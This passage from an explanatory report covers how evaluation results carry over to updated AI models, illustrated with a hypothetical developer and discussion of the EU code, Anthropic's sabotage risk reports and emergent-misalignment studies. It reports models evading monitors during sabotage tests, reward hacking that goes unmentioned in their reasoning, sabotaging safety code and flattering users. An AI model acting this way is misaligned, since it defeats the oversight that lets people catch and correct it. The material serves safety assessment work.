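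An "unclear" result should not count as a pass. Reynolds allows three verdicts, as the law-firm example shows. The firm will accept AI-drafted memos if it can show that fewer than 3% still contain a serious defect after a lawyer's review. One defective memo in 200 gives an upper confidence bound of 2.35%, which supports the claim. Two in 200 give an upper bound of 3.11%, so the result is unclear and the firm hasn't met its condition. Eighteen in 200 give a lower bound of 5.90%, which defeats the claim.

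A conclusion about one part of a system can also stop applying even though that part hasn't changed. Suppose LK-11 misbehaves in 2% of jobs and Larkfield's monitor catches 90% of those cases, so 0.2% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. LK-42 misbehaves in only 1% of jobs, but more subtly, and the same monitor catches 60% of those cases, so 0.4% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. Larkfield would have expected 0.1% if it had combined LK-42's new rate with the monitor's old one. It needs to test the monitor again on LK-42's misbehaviour.

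Average scores can hide changes, just as an unchanged refusal rate can. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers compared benchmark results with and without irrelevant text added to the questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was under 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by a median of about 6.8 points. The experiment changed the questions, not the model, but a model update could produce the same pattern, so Larkfield should compare capability scores question by question too.

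### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's voluntary code of practice has rules for one kind of argument that earlier results carry over to a new model. Independent experts prepared the code, published on 10 July 2025, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The developer makes this claim for one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify on the risk from biological weapons but not on the risk from cyberattacks.

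Appendix 2 sets three conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
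- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

The benchmark condition works best for dangerous abilities, where a lower score is safer. A model can score lower on every capability test and still behave worse, so whether earlier results about behaviour still apply depends almost entirely on the third condition. That condition covers only differences that the developer knows about or could foresee.

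If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model and its least restricted version after release, or publish a summary of its safety report on the model. The developer must still assess the risk itself, although it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that remains appropriate. It must also justify the claim of similarity in its report to the EU's AI Office.

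So the exemption reduces outside checks more than it reduces the developer's own work. There is a reasonable case for this, because skilled evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on models that bring new risks. But if a developer wrongly claims similarity, the exemption also removes the outside evaluators most likely to notice the mistake. Only the AI Office would then be left to find it, by reading the developer's justification.

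The code's glossary specifies that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so Larkfield would have to name two snapshots. How the appendix applies within one lineage is less clear, because the Commission's guidelines treat all of Larkfield's variants as the same model. For LK-41, Larkfield would probably rely on the general permission to reuse assessments that are still appropriate. That permission has no detailed conditions, but Larkfield could adopt the three conditions voluntarily.

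### Small steps that add up

Suppose LK-04 scores 50% on a test of hacking skill, and Larkfield has decided to add safeguards at 53%. It then ships ten updates, each of which raises the true score by half a point. If Larkfield compares each version only with the one before, it will conclude each time that nothing important has changed. But the sixth updated version will reach the threshold, and the tenth will score 55%.

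No single comparison is likely to reveal the problem. If each version answers its own random set of 400 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, seven times the size of each step.

The EU code's requirements for a reference model largely prevent this. A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report that the AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Larkfield would therefore have to compare its tenth update with LK-04, not with the ninth. If LK-04 later lost its status as a safe reference, Larkfield would have six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped.

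Samwald and colleagues don't explicitly rule out using a model that relied on the exemptions as the next reference. They describe the exempted work as part of the full process, which suggests that a model without it hasn't completed that process. This seems the better reading, but a developer could argue that a process with permitted exemptions is complete, and then the chain of small steps could start again. The exception for models on the market before July 2025 matters less each month, because few new frontier models would score as low as those do. The largest gap may be within a lineage, where updates are most frequent and the appendix may not apply.

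Larkfield can close these gaps by limiting the total rise since the last fully assessed version to, say, two points, regardless of the number of updates.

### OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's pilot report

In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI briefly argued that test results from a near-final checkpoint still applied to the checkpoint it released on 5 December. OpenAI and outside red-teamers had tested the near-final checkpoint for severe risks. OpenAI said that both checkpoints had the same base model and that the later training had brought incremental improvements in following instructions and formats.

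This identified the reference and the main difference, which is more than many developers did at the time. But the argument is stronger for some results than for others. A test of biological knowledge depends largely on the base model, so those results probably carried over. A long agentic task can fail because the model misreads an instruction or formats a command wrongly, and OpenAI had just reduced these weaknesses. OpenAI could have checked with little effort by repeating a few agentic tests on the release version.

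Anthropic set out a much more detailed argument the following year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. The evidence mainly concerned one model, Claude Opus 4. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) also listed 13 claims on which the conclusion depended, each with an example of something that could undermine it. A later model would be covered if none of these things had happened. The more specific limits include these:

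| Subject | What would call the conclusion into doubt |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A newly fine-tuned model enters broad use, unless it is a small "patch" |
| Reasoning | A gain worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or much more reasoning outside readable text |
| Scale | Five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or a pre-training gain equivalent to five times the compute |
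| Sabotage tests | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 |
| Visibility | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does in a risky setting |
| Human review | A critical safety or security task runs almost entirely without expert review |

Other limits concern the world outside the model, such as research showing that a model could fool the audit, or a major government relying heavily on AI for important decisions. If a limit is crossed, Anthropic has to investigate further, though the model isn't necessarily unsafe. For a new fine-tune, repeating part of the alignment audit could be enough.

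The limits are unusually concrete, but some allow large changes. In one sabotage test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4 managed this in 26% of attempts when it had a hidden place to write its thoughts, so it failed in 74%. If failure means any attempt that doesn't succeed unnoticed, a later model could succeed in 63% of attempts without crossing the limit for sabotage tests. The limit on scale compares each model with the previous covered one, not with Opus 4, so scale could grow 64-fold through three fourfold increases without crossing it. The limit on reasoning is measured from Opus 4, so such a series would probably cross it early, which is a good reason to have several limits.

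Anthropic applied the list to three newer models. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1, after a lighter audit that used the sabotage test described above, an automated auditor and published tests of agentic misbehaviour. The report didn't cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because both were more aware of being tested and Sonnet was also more capable. All three models came out before Anthropic finished the report, so by the time it was finished, there were already two newer models it didn't cover.

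In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low and believed that this would also hold for other models within the stated limits. It rated Anthropic's reasoning on both extensions as sufficient. METR was fairly well informed, since it had seen unredacted drafts and asked staff questions. But its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied partly on information that Anthropic withheld from the public, and METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

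METR also raised three significant objections, although it didn't think any of them changed the overall conclusion. The first two were that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing about them in its reasoning, and that it might recognise tests without writing about that. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. All three concern the reference case, and any mistake there carries over to conclusions about later models that rely on it. If Opus 4 had fooled the original audit, a shorter version of the same audit would be a poor way to find out whether Opus 4.1 was doing so too.

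Reusing earlier results still saves considerable work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people, and no company could repeat that for every fine-tune.

Anthropic later wrote a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. It lists experience with prior models as one of several sources of evidence, rather than as enough to cover the new model outright. Comparisons between models were still important in August 2026, when Anthropic's risk report, according to the blog thezvi, described the internal Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The report also described Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 as smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That is not very reassuring by itself, because the jump to Mythos Preview was large enough for Anthropic to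 restrict that model.

### Small changes with wide effects

Anthropic's exception for "patches" covers fine-tuning that takes less than 5% of the compute used to fine-tune the model it already evaluated, if Anthropic doesn't expect the change to affect alignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence against relying on the size of a change.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without disclosing them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the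 researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Their control experiments matter even more to an argument that earlier results still apply to a fine-tuned model. Misalignment stayed at about zero in a model fine-tuned on secure code, and in one fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a security class. Fine-tunes of the same size, on much the same code, had completely different effects, so no limit on compute could have distinguished them. The researchers also trained a version that became misaligned only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, which light tests without that phrase would have missed.

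Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in models with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found it after both reinforcement learning and training on examples, and largely reversed it with a few hundred good examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training also tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12% of the time.

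These experiments don't show that most small changes are dangerous. In the earlier ones, the researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and most of the misbehaviour was alarming answers rather than harmful actions. The effect also varied a lot between models. It is a minor worry for LK-41, which has had no new training data. It is more serious for LK-42, because reinforcement learning on real experiments could reward the model for faking a good result.

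A training error can also make a model look better on the measure that a light test uses. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google penalized reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in that reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

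A check that only looked for mentions of hacking would have shown a large improvement. If hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but they are enough to show that Larkfield should ask whether each change could have affected the test as well as the model.

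The developer may also not know about every change. When METR reviewed the pilot report, it asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Because an honest list of differences can still be wrong, Larkfield should run a few light tests on conclusions that no listed difference seems to affect.

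Anthropic found no major safety-relevant changes in its earlier models' behaviour between internal testing, use by staff and use by customers. Problems that appeared after release, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the task, had generally appeared in testing too. This is good evidence that results for one snapshot carry over between settings, at least for the common problems that staff and users notice, but weaker evidence that they carry over from one snapshot to the next.

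Anthropic compared Opus 4 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and found mixed results. The two were about equally good at secretly underperforming on research tasks, with a difference within the margin of error. In the test with a harmful side task, Opus 4 succeeded more often than Sonnet 3.7 when the model had a hidden place to write (26% versus 16%), but less often when the monitor could read the model's reasoning (0% versus 11%). Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in that reasoning, despite instructions not to. Assuming that Sonnet 3.7's general sabotage ability carried over to Opus 4 would have underestimated Opus 4 in the first setting and overestimated it in the second.

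### The cost of proof

Larkfield can't show that LK-41 behaves exactly like LK-04, but it can try to rule out a change that is large enough to matter. Suppose LK-04 gives harmful answers in 2% of difficult conversations, and Larkfield wants to rule out a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a version whose rate really is 3%, and it wants an 80% chance of passing one whose rate is still 2%. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

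n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate of 2%, d is the difference of one percentage point, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 2,400 runs per version.

Even with that many runs, Larkfield would fail to clear one unchanged version in five. It could save some runs by reusing LK-04's old results if the test and its conditions are the same. It could also drop the comparison and test only whether LK-41's rate is below a fixed limit of 3%, which takes about 1,600 runs if the true rate is 2%.

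Small changes take many more questions to rule out than large ones, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. For a score near 50%, Larkfield would need about 1,240 questions per version to rule out a rise of five points, and about 124,000 to rule out a rise of half a point. This is another reason to compare each update with a fixed reference, since checking for an accumulated change of five points takes about a hundredth as many questions as checking for a single half-point step.

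If a behaviour is rare, Larkfield may see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. So 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. Mythos Preview covers up its actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts, so showing by testing alone that a new version does so as rarely would take about three million clean runs.

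All these figures are valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Reynolds points out that repeating a prompt gives a tester more information about the same case but doesn't add new cases. If Larkfield runs 24 prompts 100 times each, it has 2,400 results about only 24 situations.

Larkfield could probably run 2,400 varied conversations with the chat product overnight. LK-42's jobs each last a week, so 2,400 of them would take 46 years of agent time, or 24 weeks with 100 copies working at once, and the engineers would have replaced LK-42 long before they finished. Larkfield can instead run a few dozen jobs in situations that encourage cheating and read the results closely. That could reveal a serious problem, but it couldn't rule out a rise from 2% to 3%, so Larkfield should still have a person approve each training run.

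## Deciding when to test again

Larkfield worked out by hand which earlier results still apply to LK-41 and LK-42, but it can't do that for every change because its engineers edit prompts, add tools and retrain variants every week. The team that wants a change is also usually the one that describes it as minor, so the company should write down which changes trigger a new test before anyone has a particular change to defend.

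A trigger can start a half-hour automated test instead of a full assessment, and Larkfield can use the result to decide whether a person should look further. This lets Larkfield use sensitive triggers without spending a week on every new prompt.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Every three months | Slow or unrecorded changes | Jumps between two dates | Rush the test, or make a big change the day after it |
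| Training | Four times the training compute | Large new training runs | Small fine-tunes with large effects | Split one run into several |
| Measured capability | A two-point rise on a hacking test | Stronger versions, whatever the cause | Abilities outside the test | Train on similar questions, or test with a poor scaffold |
| Behaviour | New answers to stored dangerous requests | Weaker refusals, flattery, cheating | Rare behaviour and unfamiliar situations | Tune the model on the stored requests |
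| Permissions or use | An agent may now launch training runs | More potential for harm from the same weights | People slowly checking an agent less | Keep the written rule but stop enforcing it |
| Incidents | An agent deletes another team's data | Problems that every test missed | Harm that nobody notices | Define "incident" narrowly, or monitor less |

A regular schedule is the only trigger for retesting that works when nobody knows that anything has changed. It also catches changes outside the company. A year after Larkfield freezes a snapshot, attackers may have better scaffolds for it and evaluators may have better tests, even though its weights are the same.

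Developers can easily record training compute and can estimate it before a run begins, so it is useful for planning tests of a new base model. It is a poor guide to the effects of small changes. The fine-tune that led GPT-4o to praise AI enslaving humans used only 6,000 examples.

A capability trigger is closer to what the assessor cares about, but finding out whether it applies requires a large enough test. Suppose Larkfield wants to act on a two-point rise in a hacking score near 50%. If each version answers its own random set of 400 questions, an unchanged version will appear to have risen by at least two points about 29% of the time. Across 40 variants, that is 11 or 12 false alarms in every round, and staff would soon ignore them. With about 3,400 questions per version, the rate falls to 5%, or two false alarms per round. Larkfield would need fewer questions if both versions answered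 the same ones.

Larkfield should investigate large improvements in behaviour as well as declines. A trigger based only on declines would have missed the problem in Google's small training run, where the model's output mentioned hacking less often even though the model hacked more.

A permission trigger takes little effort because software can detect the change, and it can prompt a new test before anyone uses the new permission. Changes in use are harder to detect. Suppose researchers must approve each training run that LK-11 proposes. In the first month they spend four minutes on each plan. By the third month the agent proposes ten times as many runs, and they spend 20 seconds on each. The human check has almost disappeared, even though nobody has changed a permission. Larkfield could set a trigger for this too, such as a median review time below one minute.

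Incidents are the best evidence that earlier tests missed something, as OpenAI found with the long-running internal model it paused, but they are noticed only after the damage is done. Near misses help because an agent that tries to get past a block and fails has shown the same tendency without doing the damage. Larkfield should count incidents per monitored hour, because otherwise a team could appear to have fewer incidents just by monitoring fewer sessions.

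### The EU code's light tests and full reassessments

The EU's code of practice combines most of these triggers. Under Measure 1.2, Samwald and colleagues ask developers to run light tests, such as automated ones, at set points throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and must justify them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available to the running model, or the model's "affordances", roughly what its tools and surroundings let it do.

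The light tests don't have to meet the code's full standards for evaluations. If these tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident give cause for concern, the developer has to extend the assessment or carry out the full process. In the full process, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

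The full process is always due before a model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.6 it is due again when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The code gives five examples:

- A condition that the developer itself listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power per task.
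- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment, such as much better test methods.

The last two can apply even when Larkfield has changed nothing. For example, if a competitor's similar model helps somebody attack a hospital network, Larkfield may have to reconsider its own model.

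If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full process and update its report before offering the new version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. LK-42 is an internal agent, so Larkfield could let its researchers use the new version during the assessment, but it would have to finish the assessment before selling the agent to customers. The stricter deadline protects the public from a faulty product, but does less to address the risk from an agent that can alter Larkfield's next model.

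A rule like Measure 7.6 also depends on whether the developer recognises a change as material. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an improvement, and its standard test results supported that view. Such a rule might not have delayed the release, even if flattery had counted as a systemic risk. The light tests matter here because they run at points fixed in advance, whatever the developer believes about a particular update.

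As a backstop, the code also requires the developer to give the AI Office an updated report, based on the full process, at least every six months for any model that is among the developer's most capable on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk.

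The exception for an upcoming release saves a developer from writing a report on a model that it is about to surpass, but releases can be delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay in January. If a developer skipped updating its report because a stronger model was three weeks away, then delayed that model by six weeks, the old report would stay in place for nine weeks. The exception would presumably end once the developer knew about the delay, but the update would already be late by then.

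The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much firmer, but they don't apply to testing. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to send a first report about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. If somebody stole LK-04's weights, Larkfield would have five days to report it to the AI Office, but no rule sets a deadline for Larkfield to finish reassessing the risk.

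Developers have more time to bring older models into line with the AI Act. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How companies time their assessments

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, but by October 2024 one round had finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The three-month schedule had also led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

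Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the longer interval. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure what those improvements added. Below these limits, Anthropic did not have to test further unless its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordered an assessment.

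In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this schedule of tests with risk reports published every three to six months. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. The policy therefore relies on arguments about risk, which the company can support with whatever evidence seems best at the time.

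Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, adds two triggers for an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model. The first applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. The second applies when an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of all the models Anthropic has analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

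The second trigger matters most when a developer holds a strong model back. A release trigger has no effect during a six-week delay, even if staff use the model every day. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier, not when staff start using it. Without that determination, the model might not be covered until the next scheduled report. A report's coverage date can be 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months later, so a model that entered use the day after a coverage date could go almost seven months without appearing in a report.

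Anthropic partly makes up for this by reviewing its earlier decisions. In each report, it has to discuss how it decided to deploy riskier internal models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The review should discourage careless decisions, although it comes too late to prevent the first one.

The models used for comparison in the off-cycle rules have also changed. Under version 3.0, a new public model was compared with those in the latest risk report. Under version 3.4, it is compared with any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, including in a system card. This avoids repeating work, but the comparison may now be with a model that was analysed more briefly than it would be in a risk report.

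OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on events than on dates. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that its existing safeguards report doesn't address. Examples include significant agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Small updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains are also covered. Including these is sensible, but OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only if it also tests updates that it doesn't expect to improve capabilities.

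Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework instead asks for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Staff can use their judgement in applying these terms, so outsiders have little to check.

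*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic specified its testing frequency in terms of both time and compute, and it scored 100% on that criterion. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

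These scores measure written commitments rather than good practice. Anthropic's perfect score was for a rule it has since replaced. A company can also test often without promising to, as OpenAI did when it required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use. But a regulator can only hold a company to a schedule it has committed to, and the study suggests that most companies had no such schedule.

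### Separating tests from disclosure

Laws and company policies often ask for action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining these words. Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace them with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
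| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Updated documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, search component, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | A logged disclosure within a fixed time |

The main advantage is that small changes require little work. A developer that had to repeat every test after each new prompt would either stop improving its prompts or stop obeying the rule. A log entry takes a few minutes and can still be useful. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for a month about three changes to settings and software. A public log with the date of each change would have helped them start investigating.

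The component trigger also covers parts of the system that many current rules barely mention, since those rules mostly concern the model's weights. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a new prompt matters before disclosing it.

However, the consequences don't always match the risk. Permission to launch training runs counts as tool access, so on a literal reading Larkfield could give it to LK-42 and only log the change. GPT-4o's flattery might have counted as drift, and OpenAI would then have updated its documents while people kept using the flattering version. Larkfield could solve much of this by running a light test for every component change to see whether either of the other triggers applied. For wider permissions, it should go straight to a new safety case.

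Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their thresholds are only illustrative, and that their proposal leaves open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, which are partly questions of values. They also acknowledge that it fits hosted APIs best, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can change the model without the developer's knowledge.

They also warn that a developer could tune its model to do well on the reference tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Changing the questions regularly, or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, would make this harder but not impossible. However, if the questions change, the new version's score can't be compared directly with the old version's. Larkfield's register keeps the weights of retired variants, so it can run the old reference model and the new version on the same new questions and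 compare the results.

### How long a result can last

Companies that retest models at fixed intervals have mostly chosen round numbers, such as three or six months. A better interval would depend on how close the model is to a dangerous level of capability and how quickly it is improving.

Suppose the last version that Larkfield fully assessed scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that merges many benchmarks. From the test results, the assessor judges that the safety case would still hold for a version scoring 165. Larkfield has a buffer of 5 points. If capability rises by r points a year, a buffer of B points lasts B/r years. The next assessment has to finish before then, so if it takes T years, it has to start T years earlier:

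longest safe interval = B/r − T

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, a 5-point rise takes 5/14 of a year, or 4.3 months. If the assessment takes one month, Larkfield has to start it within 3.3 months.

| Progress per year | Buffer lasts | Latest start of the next assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 4.3 months | 3.3 months |
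| 28 points | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 56 points | 1.1 months | 2 days |

Doubling the rate cuts the interval by two thirds, because the test still takes a month. At 60 points a year the interval falls to zero, so Larkfield would have to test faster, build a larger buffer or slow down.

The buffer runs from the day Larkfield freezes the snapshot for testing, so if it publishes the results a month later, only 3.3 of the 4.3 months remain. Measurement error also reduces the buffer. If the assessed version's true score could be 2 points higher than the measured one, only 3 points of the buffer are usable, and the next assessment has to start within about 1.6 months of publication. Larkfield should also use the rate at which its own best internal variants are improving, because they may be improving faster than the models on the market.

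The same formula gives the buffer each schedule needs. With one month for testing and progress of 14 points a year, a three-month interval needs 4.7 points and a six-month interval needs 8.2. If the rate of progress doubles, they need 9.3 and 16.3. The six-month limits in the EU code and in Anthropic's policy therefore seem too long to rely on without the event-based triggers that both also include, unless the models have very wide margins.

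#### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes that capability rises steadily, but a single release can raise it sharply. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the average rate of progress, that 5-point increase would have taken 4.3 months.

If Larkfield made a jump like that the day after freezing a snapshot for testing, the jump would use up its whole buffer. Under the formula, Larkfield could still wait 3.3 months before starting the next assessment. Halving the interval wouldn't help much, because a single jump could still use up the buffer. A buffer large enough for one such jump plus the ordinary progress of a three-month schedule would be nearly 10 points, and Larkfield would have to add safeguards much earlier to get it.

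The record compares two companies' releases, so it doesn't measure how abruptly the ability appeared inside Anthropic. The ability may have improved gradually from one internal checkpoint to the next. If so, light tests during training could have tracked the improvement in smaller steps, which is a strong reason to test before the model is finished. But developers can't count on gradual change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

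Larkfield should therefore treat the interval as a maximum, and also test whenever it has a new base model or a light test shows a large gain. A law could guarantee time for these tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. According to a Russian news report, РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), Amodei has called for a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. That would allow time for a month of tests and some repairs. How much the pause reduced internal risk would depend on whether the company's own staff and agents also had to stop using the model.

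### Rules for six changes

Larkfield can now write its own rules. If several changes ship together, it should apply the strictest rule that applies to any of them and test the combined system. It should measure every gain against the last fully assessed version. Someone outside the team that wants the change should decide which rule applies.

The rules also need a default consequence for missed tests. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 probably did little harm, but a deadline without a consequence makes longer delays more likely. At Larkfield, a system whose test is overdue could go back to its previous version, and an agent could lose its permission to launch training runs until the assessor has finished.

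Two triggers apply even if nobody proposes a change. Each of the five systems with its own safety case gets a new assessment within 3.3 months of the last one, or sooner if progress speeds up. After a serious incident or near miss, Larkfield restricts the system at once and tests it in the situation that went wrong.

| Change | Minimum before use | When a full assessment is due |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt for the chat product | Log the change, replay the 400 stored requests and run the flattery test | If the product newly answers dangerous requests, or its behaviour changes clearly more than between two runs of the old version |
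| Compressed copy of LK-04 (LK-41) | The same replay, plus short capability tests | If refusals weaken, or any dangerous ability rises unexpectedly |
| Four times the token budget for the coding agent | Short capability tests at the new budget, and a few long jobs in an isolated environment | If a score has risen by more than two points since the last full assessment, or the agent behaves differently in long jobs |
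| Another round of reinforcement learning for LK-11 | Capability and behaviour screens, then use by two or three researchers who approve each training run | For each earlier conclusion where the screen shows a clear change or gives an unclear result |
| Permission for LK-42 to launch training runs without approval | A new safety case, including a test of whether the monitor catches this agent's misbehaviour | Always, for the deployment; capability results can carry over if the weights and tools are the same |
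| New base model | Light tests at set points during training, then full capability and behaviour tests before general use by staff | Always; no result from the old lineage carries over without a new argument |

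## Assessing the developer between model tests

Larkfield's rules require a new test when someone changes a particular system or when that system's test is due. An assessor can also estimate how much risk all the models in use at the company posed over a stated period, such as October 2026. The assessor then doesn't have to decide which variants count as new, and should include those that staff used for a week and then dropped.

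Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for assessing more than the final checkpoint. By the time that checkpoint is tested, a misaligned model may already have interfered with the training of its successor, and the test can't show whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

### What the assessor examines

The assessor starts with Larkfield's strongest internal models, because they limit what any agent there could do. The assessor then checks what each agent has permission to change and how much of its work anybody monitors. Incidents and near misses are evidence of what went wrong in practice. The assessor also needs the company's plans, since a judgement about October is less useful if Larkfield intends to remove a human check in November.

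A rough calculation can combine some of this. Suppose an agent runs N sessions in the period and a share p of them go wrong. The company monitors a share c of the sessions, and the monitor catches a share m of the failures in those. Then

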